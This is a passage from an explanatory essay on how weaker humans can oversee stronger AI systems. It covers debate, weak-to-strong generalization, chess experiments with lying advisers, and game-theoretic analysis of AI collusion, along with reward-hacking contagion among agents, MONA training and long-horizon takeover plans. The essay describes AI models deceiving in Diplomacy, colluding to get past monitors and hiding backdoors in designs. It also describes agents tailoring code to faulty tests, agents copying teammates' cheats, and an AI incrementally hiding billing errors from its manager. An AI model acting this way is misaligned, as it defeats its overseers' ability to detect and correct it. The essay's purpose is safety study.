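Engels and colleagues calculated these chains but tested only single steps. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, but an error at one step could make errors at the next more likely. It also assumes that an AI that has lost one game can serve as a trusted overseer in the next. Catching an AI sabotaging one program does not make that AI honest, so developers would need a way to use successful supervision to produce a trustworthy model.

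### Beyond the models tested

The 14 models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The success rates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines past the data, on the assumption that no rating levels off. But the researchers' theory predicts that ratings eventually do level off. A judge too weak to follow a debate would be on the flat part at the bottom of the curve, where a small improvement in her ability would not raise her rating as a judge.

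Stronger models might also play differently. The attackers in the study were told to deceive but not trained to, whereas some critics trained against a fixed judge, as described earlier, learned to make it reject correct answers. A debater trained this way could become harder to judge as it improved, and the flat line would then slope upwards. Similarly, a model that learned to write subtle backdoors would gain more from its ability than the models in the study did.

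The scale uses Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect what voters like, and no person has a rating on it as an overseer. A developer therefore couldn't tell from these figures whether an AI was 100 or 1,000 points ahead of her. The study is more useful for comparing kinds of oversight, because it shows which role gains more from extra ability.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate tries to help an overseer reach better verdicts. *Weak-to-strong generalization* accepts that her verdicts will contain mistakes, and relies on the stronger model to learn something better from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI with experiments in which a small model took the overseer's place:

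1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. Train a larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show what it could have achieved.

The larger model could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Researchers hope it has already learned the task in its earlier training, and that the labels only show it which part of its knowledge to use. If the manager mislabels some past repairs at random, an AI that already recognises a sound repair can use that knowledge to match most of her labels, and it will disagree with her about many of the rest. If her mistakes follow a pattern, it may become the human simulator described earlier.

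In the experiments, larger models consistently outperformed their teachers. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on the data used to train ChatGPT's scoring model, the task closest to learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

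They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting people, so it could copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 was also trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman work.

### Later results

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a student can outperform its teacher partly by combining the teacher's knowledge with its own. Suppose a student with 60% accuracy learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. If their mistakes were independent before training, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the questions, so combining their knowledge could raise the student's accuracy above the teacher's. On this view, that part of the gain should shrink as teacher and student become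 more alike.

The size of the gain varies widely. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tested the extra confidence term on three sets of questions with GPT-2 as the teacher. The term recovered 61% of the gap on one set, 27% on another and −11% on the third, where the student ended up worse than its teacher. The paper's own method uses a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows an answer, so that training can rely on weak labels more selectively. This raised the three results to 65%, 35% and 15%.

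*Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the problem as choosing which of the teacher's labels to trust. According to its review of earlier work, students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, partly because they inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes. Confident but wrong labels are especially harmful when the new questions differ from the old ones.

In 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) compared human researchers with AI agents on a task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. The researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the performance gap between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

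That figure does not mean the problem is solved. The agents' two most representative methods both worked on mathematics as well, but only one worked on programming. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect they drew out too little of what the model knew, and have not ruled out that a better version would work.

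The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Calculating that score required the correct answers, so a developer supervising a superhuman model would not have it. The agents looked for ways around the task, too. On the mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them predict the labels without learning anything from the weak teacher.

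High accuracy on a test doesn't rule out selective dishonesty either. *Thinking Out Loud* describes earlier work on *weak-to-strong deception*, in which a strong model behaves as its supervisor expects only in areas she can check. If the test questions all come from those areas, such a model could appear to have recovered the whole gap.

### Choosing between chess programs

Chess gives researchers a more direct way to test how well a weak player uses strong advice. Ratings measure the skill gap, and researchers can check the advice afterwards with programs far stronger than any person. By 2015, the best programs had ratings above 3100, while the best human players struggled to reach 2900. Yet in "freestyle" tournaments, where people may consult several programs, people with programs had done better than programs alone. One person who had won three such tournaments had no chess rating.

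Lipton and Regan (2015) explore how this could work through a series of puzzles in *Playing Chess With the Devil*. In the simplest, Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and she cannot judge positions herself. Before choosing a move, she takes each move she could make and has the program play both sides from there to the end of the game. If the program's recommended move leads to a loss and another move leads to a win, she plays the other move. This works because if the program makes its only mistake in the current position, it will play perfectly afterwards, so she can see from the finished games which move wins. With 30 possible moves and 80 moves left in each game, the program must play about 2,400 moves for her to choose one.

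In another puzzle, Alice has two programs. One is perfect, the other can make up to two mistakes, and she does not know which is which. She is choosing between two moves, so she has each program play out both. If the programs agree about the result of a move, they are right, because one of them is perfect. They can disagree about both moves only if the flawed program made a mistake after each one. Lipton and Regan showed that Alice can always choose correctly if both mistakes must occur in the same line of play. They left open the case where the mistakes can occur in separate lines.

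These programs make mistakes but do not lie. Regan (2015), in *Games With Oracles That Lie*, turned the puzzles into a more general game and kept that restriction, despite the title. A deceptive program could also play badly for one side in the test games to make a losing move look like a winning one. Alice's method also depends on playing a game to the end and then taking the moves back, but the manager cannot run her company for a year with Repair A and then go back and try Repair B.

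Freestyle results may also exaggerate what the person contributes. A reader of the puzzles pointed out that combining several programs usually beats using one, whether or not a person does the combining. A fairer test would compare a person who chooses between two programs against an automatic rule that chooses between the same two.

### Advisers who may want the player to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed training chess advisers that lie. Each player receiving advice would have one adviser, trained either to help the player win or to make it lose. The player would be told the probability of each kind of adviser but not which kind it had. All the players would be AIs at first, so that they could play millions of games, and people could later replace the advised player.

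The researchers wanted to know how high the probability that the adviser is friendly must be before a player should consider its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse for human oversight than one of 20%. They noted that even an adviser that is probably hostile can be worth following when there is little to lose. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a random guess finds it 10% of the time, while following an adviser with a 15% chance of being friendly finds it 15% of the time.

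Another of their examples shows why good advice may not prove good intentions. The player opens two of many doors, one at a time, and gets advice before each. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. A friendly adviser points to the large prize first. A deceptive adviser would never give that prize away, so a player who finds it can trust the advice about the second door.

Now suppose that another door hides a trap. The trap works only if the player opens that door second, and it takes away far more than the large prize is worth. A deceptive adviser then gains by leading the player to the large prize first, because the player will trust its advice about the second door. No advice about the first door can therefore prove that an adviser is friendly. Chess is more like the game with the trap, since one blunder can undo many good moves.

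The best move may look strange to a weak player, so a friendly adviser may have to suggest a strong move that also looks good. A deceptive adviser needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. Both need to understand how people judge moves, a skill that chess ratings do not measure.

### The Deception Chess games

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested testing whether chess players play better with advice from three experts if two of them are lying. An organiser called Zane arranged two such games and described the first in *Deception Chess*. Everyone discussed each move in an online chat. The player knew that some advisers were lying but not which ones.

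| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | Up to about 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% sure that a liar was the honest one | Identified both liars |

The ratings are rough and come from different scales. If Alex was 400 points weaker than the program, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 9% without help. An adviser 300 points stronger than the program could expect about 85%.

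Alex won even though the adviser he trusted, Aphyer, was a liar. He judged each move instead of trying to work out who was lying, avoided risky positions, and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. However, Aphyer had planned to give honest advice at first and betray him later, and the program collapsed before the betrayal.

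Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move that the other two advisers also thought was good. Aphyer, one of those two, invented a danger that the queen would get trapped, to steer Alex towards a weaker move and win his trust. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later in the game, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position, but the others were suspicious and Alex chose a different move.

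In the second game, one of the liars, Blake, suggested capturing a rook in a way that let the opponent take Max's queen. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and captured the rook immediately. Afterwards he said he was sure Blake was lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but once told, he identified the other one with 90% confidence. The two games show that spotting the liars and making good decisions are different skills.

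The organiser and players had doubts about both games. The first had a smaller skill gap than they wanted and lasted only two and a half hours. In the second, Max was unfamiliar with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. The game had a three-hour limit, so he often had to decide quickly. The organiser thought this made the game a less accurate model of the real problem. One reader disagreed, arguing that people supervising advanced AI will also be confused and short of time. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers.

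The second game also suggested one way a larger gap could help liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles. Conor found it harder to show that his principles applied better than the liars'.

### Debates about single positions

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a shorter format, writing the arguments of two imaginary AIs about a single position. In one position, three readers, including a strong player rated 2100, reported choosing the move that the deceptive AI recommended. The two moves were close in quality, so this was a hard test. One reader agreed with the honest AI at first, but lost trust in it because its argument was too long for him to check beyond about three moves, which he took as a sign of deception.

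In another position, the same reader could question both AIs, and he chose the deceptive one with 75% confidence. Its move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. Even with a computer's analysis, he could not see after six moves why the position was losing.

He had never asked the honest AI about the line of play that refuted the liar's move, and the rules did not let the AIs answer each other. In a debate like the one Irving and colleagues designed, the honest AI could have raised that line without being asked. He might still not have believed it, because he could follow so little of the line.

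### What a handful of games can show

One win and one loss are consistent with almost any long-run success rate, from about 1% to 99%. The two games also had different players, advisers and opponents, so even that range assumes they were more alike than they were. They do show some ways things can go wrong. A player may reject good advice because it looks suspicious, or follow bad advice because there is no time to think.

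A useful estimate would take many more games. Suppose a player scores 9% without help and 24% with advice, the same improvement as gaining 200 rating points against an opponent rated 400 points higher. About 40 games would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At two and a half hours per game for a player and three advisers, that is about 400 hours of people's time. Having language models play these roles would take less of it, but the results would depend on how closely a weak model resembles a confused person.

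## Is a weak player safer among many strong opponents?

A beginner who plays chess against a champion will lose. In a contest among several champions, she might hope to do better, because they would be busy with one another and one might want her as an ally. Some people similarly hope that if many powerful AI systems with different goals compete, they may hold each other back and leave people safe.

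The comparison conflates three kinds of game. In a 1999 chess match, one strong player faced many weaker ones. In poker or the board game Diplomacy, one weak player may face several strong ones. In debate, the weak person judges two strong players who want opposite verdicts.

### One champion against the world

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a game against anyone on the internet who wanted to vote. Kasparov played white, the two sides moved on alternate days, and four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move to the World Team (Marko and Haworth, *The Kasparov-World Match*, 1999). Voters could choose one of these moves or propose their own, and the team played the move with the most votes (Microsoft, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*, 1999). Kasparov won after 62 moves. Microsoft, which organised the match, counted more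 than 3 million visitors from over 75 countries.

The team's resistance owed a lot to one coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush. On move 10 she suggested a new move, which Kasparov called great. According to *Kasparov versus the World*, this raised her standing, so the team played her recommendation every time from move 10 to move 50, even when the other three coaches disagreed. Kasparov later claimed he had really been playing her management team, which Krush denied.

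Voting alone would have helped the World Team much less. Suppose 30% of voters find the best move, 40% fall for the same attractive mistake, and the rest scatter their votes. The mistake wins whether there are a thousand voters or a million. The World Team could do better because its members shared a goal, saw the whole board, had time to discuss each move and found someone worth following. Many overseers of one AI could divide their work in the same way. But the match doesn't show how a weak player fares among strong ones, since the only strong player was the opponent. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* points out that chess programs were merely helpful in 1999. A team playing today would mostly be choosing between moves that programs suggest.

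### What changes with a third player

In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can guarantee itself a certain average result. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player can break even on average by choosing at random. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, an average result that one player can secure whatever the other does. A beginner may not be able to find the strategy that secures it, but if she plays that strategy, her opponent cannot make it fail by changing plans.

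With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer gives this protection, because the other players can abandon their own equilibrium strategies together. A player can guarantee herself only what she would get if everyone else combined against her, which may be nothing.

Suppose three players divide a dollar by majority vote. An equal split gives each about 33 cents, but any two players can vote to take 50 cents each and leave the third with nothing. That deal isn't safe either. The excluded player can offer one of the others 60 cents and keep 40, and whoever is now left out can make a better offer in turn. No division can stop this. To satisfy every possible pair, each pair would need to receive at least a dollar in total:

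$$x + y \ge 1, \qquad y + z \ge 1, \qquad x + z \ge 1$$

Adding these gives $2(x+y+z) \ge 3$, so the three would need to share at least $1.50.

The excluded player always has something to offer here because her vote counts as much as anyone else's. She can even benefit from this when she is much smaller. Suppose three blocs have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a majority of 51 wins. Any two blocs can win together and none can win alone. A standard measure of voting power imagines the blocs joining a coalition in random order and records which one turns it into a majority. This is always the second to join, and each bloc comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have equal power. Small changes in the votes or the rules remove the advantage:

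| Votes | Needed to win | Smallest bloc's share of power |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | One third |
| 51, 47, 2 | 51 | None |
| 49, 49, 2 | 67 | None |

The measure also treats every order as equally likely. If the two large blocs agree with each other 90% of the time, the small bloc can decide the result only in the remaining 10%.

If the numbers stood for military strength instead of votes, the smallest party would be in much more danger. It might decide a war between two equal powers, but the winner would then no longer need it and could take everything. In a parliament, the smallest party is safer because courts and police uphold the result of the vote, and because it keeps its two votes for the next one.

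People among competing AIs would therefore need some equivalent of those two votes that no AI could take from them, perhaps legal control of money or the ability to cut off computing power. They would also need someone able to enforce their rights against the strongest AIs. If the AIs themselves ran the courts, payment systems and police, people's position would depend on the AIs' goodwill.

During training, people are more like the judge in a debate. Developers hold the AI's files, set its rewards and can turn it off, so two AIs cannot simply outvote them. Once rival companies and governments deploy their AIs, the situation becomes more like the game Diplomacy.

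### How strong players treat a weak one

Competition among strong players does not necessarily protect a weak one, as poker shows. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em. In one experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 3.2 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands.

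The copies could not collude deliberately, because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and did not adapt to them. The professionals still lost. A strong poker player makes the most money from whoever makes the most mistakes, so each strong rival who joins is another person profiting from the beginner's errors. She is safer than a country in a war mainly because the rules limit her losses. If she folded every hand, the compulsory bets would cost her at most 25 big blinds per 100 hands, and she could leave at any time.

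Pluribus also learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, without studying human games. Bluffing does not require an opponent who is bad at spotting lies. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. An opponent whose hand beats only a bluff risks $100 to win $200 by calling. If a third of such bets are bluffs, she does equally well on average whether she calls or folds.

A weak poker player can defend herself without reading faces. If she calls at random half the time, a bluff wins $100 when she folds and loses $100 when she calls, so the bluffer gains nothing on average. A manager could similarly discourage false reports by checking some at random, if her checks work. The poker defence is less reliable with a third player, because the two opponents can collude. If they secretly share their cards, they know more about the weak player's hand than either would alone,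 and they can take turns raising to drive her out.

Such alliances are central to Diplomacy. Seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves, which all take effect at once. A player usually needs someone's support to advance, but players are free to break their promises. Unlike the advisers in Deception Chess, who could only recommend moves, the other players can attack a weak player directly.

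Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), played 40 online games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. Cicero predicted what everyone would do from the board and the messages, picked a plan, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Its designers meant the messages to be honest about its current plan, but it could change that plan later.

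In *AI deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues describe a game in which this intention apparently failed. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England. However, Cicero did not succeed mainly by lying. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers about two dozen more games, in which Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at persuading or deceiving them. Later language models seem to be better at both. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the publication Every had such models play Diplomacy against each other. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its rivals. It drew Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 away from an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then eliminated Opus.

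Reputation can make promises more reliable. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, János Kramár and colleagues (2022) let agents agree on joint moves. Agents that could do this beat those that couldn't, but lost to agents that broke their agreements. When the honest agents punished agents that had broken an agreement, betrayal lost most of its advantage and promises became mostly truthful.

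The threat of retaliation protects only players who can notice a betrayal and punish it. An AI might keep every promise to other AIs because they would retaliate if it didn't, but break its promises to people, who couldn't. A reputation for keeping promises to one another would then make it easier for AIs to form an alliance that excludes people.

### Would strong AIs combine against people?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the AIs would naturally cooperate with each other but not with people. To make a reliable deal, each party has to predict whether the other will keep it, which the AIs might do by reasoning about each other's code. People could not take part, because they cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. This is a version of the divided dollar in which every player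 except humanity can make binding promises.

He expects the same problem if people use one AI to check another. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and a second reviews the designs. The first could hide in its design a new AI built to divide the world between the two of them. The reviewer could see this offer but people could not, and both the designer and the reviewer would gain if the design were approved.

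Debate makes the two AIs' rewards zero-sum to remove their motive to collude, but this works only if the AIs want nothing besides those rewards. If they also care about what happens after the debate, both could gain from a result that neither reward measures, by using strategies outside the rules of the debate.

*Godzilla Strategies*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, compares using AI to control AI with asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. The comparison comes from a joke about using unreliable software to correct unreliable hardware. The argument is weak for hardware, because engineers routinely use redundant copies and error-correcting codes to recover from faults. But an AI trying to get past a monitor might look for the cases the monitor misses, which hardware faults don't do.

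Wentworth mainly objects to plans whose primary safeguard is one AI saving people from another. Discussion of the post also considers combining hundreds or thousands of weak safeguards. If 100 safeguards each catch 5% of attacks independently, together they catch 99.4%, but they catch only 5% if they all miss the same attacks. Wentworth accepts that very good tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings might make such a strategy succeed, or at least fail in ways people could detect beforehand.

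Whether AIs would collude also depends on how often they meet. Suppose two AIs review each other's repairs to the billing program. If both conceal the flaws they find, each gets 3 points. If one reports a flaw while the other conceals, the reporter gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In this case, cooperating means concealing flaws from the manager, so she wants cooperation to fail.

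If the AIs meet only once, each gains by reporting. Now suppose that after every review there is a probability $\delta$ that they will meet again, and that each would respond to one report by reporting forever after. Concealing earns $3/(1-\delta)$ on average, and reporting straight away earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Collusion can therefore last if

$$\delta \ge \frac{5 - 3}{5 - 1} = 0.5$$

The manager can make collusion harder by changing the AIs' partners often or by paying more for a report. If she pays 11 instead of 5, the AIs need at least an 80% chance of meeting again for collusion to hold.

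Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent AIs could cooperate even if they met only once. The programmer George Hotz disagrees. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he predicts that each AI would try to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it. Hotz thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree because Yudkowsky expects AIs to be more like formal systems, while he expects them to remain inscrutable collections of numbers. If Hotz is right, one AI could not easily prove to another that it will keep a promise.

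Copies of the same model may not need proof of what the other will do. They tend to act alike when given similar instructions, so each copy has some reason to expect the other to choose as it does. Having one AI play both sides of a debate keeps the debaters equally strong, but it may also make it easier for them to collude.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent collusion by design. To collude, AIs have to recognise a willing partner, settle on a plan without being noticed and trust each other to carry it out. Developers can make each step harder by using AIs with different designs and training, giving them different information, clearing their memories between tasks, restricting their messages and rewarding any AI that exposes another. A single defector may be enough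 to reveal the plan. If each of ten AIs independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

That calculation depends heavily on the ten AIs choosing independently. If they are copies that make the same choice, they all stay silent 90% of the time. Drexler's proposal is most convincing for AIs that answer separate questions under one developer's control. It is harder to apply to AIs that belong to rival companies, remember past dealings and negotiate with one another for months. Developers also have reasons to let AIs share information, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did.

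### Failing together without an agreement

Two AIs can fail to check each other even if neither intends to collude. If they make the same mistakes, the effect on the manager may be the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this across 130 language models. A simple way to do so starts with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

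$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If this actually happens on 94% of questions, then $k$ is about 0.67. The paper's own measure also accounts for whether two wrong models gave the same wrong answer and how confident the models were. By this measure, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

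Models used as judges also favoured models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). Across nine judges, the preference remained after adjusting for differences in accuracy. These results come from questions with known answers and do not prove that similarity causes the bias. Even so, an AI reviewer could be lenient towards a similar AI without intending to help it.

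Other studies agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In one extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the jury formula used earlier, the three models count as about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent people.

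A second reviewer may add little for the manager. Suppose two AIs each miss a flaw in Repair A 10% of the time. Both miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 8% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.77.

AIs can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

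| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, and some cited it as justification in their written reasoning. Agents also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that every correct program failed, which would explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it.

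Honest teammates could help if they spoke up early enough. After a teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. In a separate experiment, though, agents tended to cheat again when a new problem followed in the same conversation.

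A manager who asked several of these agents for independent opinions could get one agent's cheat repeated many times. This could happen without collusion in the usual sense, since the agents had not agreed on anything and did not gain from each other's cheating. The effect varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's behaviour may depend on the setting. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

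Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. The manager could follow a simpler version of this rule by asking each AI for its opinion of Repair A before it sees the others' answers.

Incidents outside experiments are harder to interpret. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. In their account, the agents chose leaders and pressured one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* agrees that bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but says it is unclear how strong the effect was. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat,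 so the messages may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. That might also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

### Which features of the games carry over

A weak player's safety depends more on the rules and who enforces them than on the number of strong players. The table compares the games with AIs in training and in use.

| Feature | Poker and Diplomacy | Debate during training | AIs competing in the world |
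|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Developers set them, but an AI may find gaps | Laws apply only if someone can enforce them |
| Known payoffs | Yes | The reward is known, but the AI may want something else | Mostly unknown |
| Opposed interests | Only one can win outright, but allies can gain together at others' expense | Opposed in reward, though perhaps not in other goals | Mixed, so AIs may gain together at people's expense |
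| Private communication | Essential in Diplomacy, forbidden in poker | Developers can restrict it | Hard to prevent |
| Repeated play | A betrayed player can retaliate later | Developers can clear memories, but training preserves habits | Long-term dealings make both trust and collusion easier |
| Power to stop the game | A player can leave | Developers have it | People have it only while they control the computers and can agree to act |

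## What if the AI plans further ahead than its judge can follow?

The power to stop an AI is useful only if the person who holds it can tell when to use it. Suppose the manager approves Repair A, and the AI then proposes three more changes to the billing program, a month apart. The first combines two error logs into one. The second removes any error from that log once the new filter has dealt with it, so that nobody wastes time on solved problems. The third lets the filter mark doubtful payments as dealt with, because most of them turn out to be harmless.

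A careful engineer might have proposed any of these changes. After the third, though, the manager no longer sees payments that fail in ways the filter does not recognise. Her count of billing errors falls to zero while some customers are still being overcharged. She could have read every log and line of code on the day of each request and still found nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the changes in combination.

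The AI may not have intended this, because training that rewards a low error count also reinforces the early changes that make the count meaningless.

### Rewarding results or approved steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, then step $t$ earns

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method of judging each step in advance, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, step $t$ earns only

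$$r_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the overseer's rating of the step.

Suppose three changes that hide errors lead to a final score of 10, while three honest changes lead to a score of 6 because some errors stay visible. Ordinary training credits the first hiding change with 10 and the first honest one with 6, so it favours hiding. Under MONA, each first step is credited only with the manager's rating, which she gives without knowing the later steps. If she rates the first hiding change, a merged log, at 0.8 and the first honest one, a more detailed log, at 1, training favours the detailed log even though she has not detected the trick. If she had preferred the merged log, MONA would have taught the AI to propose it, but because of her rating rather than the final score it led to.

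Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its score rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, an evaluator rated the tests on their own merits, and the model kept writing useful ones.

In another setting, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but the scoring data was biased, so nationality helped to predict the score. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality in the summary and use the hint in the decision. With MONA, the decision's score did not count towards the reward for the summary, and the model did not learn to hint at nationality.

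In the last setting, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected one going in. But the agent earned a reward for every box, so under ordinary training it learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more than one. Under MONA, it delivered one box as intended.

The researchers knew about each trick in advance and built the setting around it, so the experiments show that MONA can work, but not how often real training needs it. MONA also offers no protection when a single step can raise the score dishonestly. Later results can also get back into training through the overseer. If the manager notices that error counts fall after changes to the log, she may start rating such changes more highly, and the experience that would normally improve her forecasts would instead teach her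 to approve the trick.

The other drawback is weaker performance, since the overseer would not approve a brilliant step that baffles her, like Move 37. Suppose the best plan she can foresee is worth 7. Ordinary training finds stranger plans that all score 10, but some are really worth 10 and others only 2. The strange plans are better on average if more than 62.5% of them are really worth 10. If the bad ones are worth −100 instead of 2, that share has to exceed about 97%. MONA is therefore most attractive where mistakes do great damage and the overseer's forecasts are fairly good.

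### Long plans made of short tasks

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the MONA paper, has argued for worrying less even about ordinary training. He expects developers to train AIs mostly on tasks that last a week, or a month at most. Taking over the world would take longer than that, he argues, so training would never reward it. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours put this argument to Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, who called it completely wrong.

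Irving thinks people who worry about this confuse the length of a plan with the length of its parts. An AI could spend a week writing a plan that covers several years, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. It needs to be able to notice and correct its own errors, and it learns to do that from week-long tasks.

Error correction can make long plans much more likely to succeed. Suppose all 100 parts of a plan must succeed, and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. Without correction, the whole plan succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If the AI notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, each part succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 61% of the time.

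Irving accepts that an AI might be bad at joining the parts together. His objection also concerns what an AI could do, not why it would want to. Week-long tasks might give it no motive for a plan lasting years, but Irving assumes that the motive could come from elsewhere, such as a training failure.

### True statements that steer the judge

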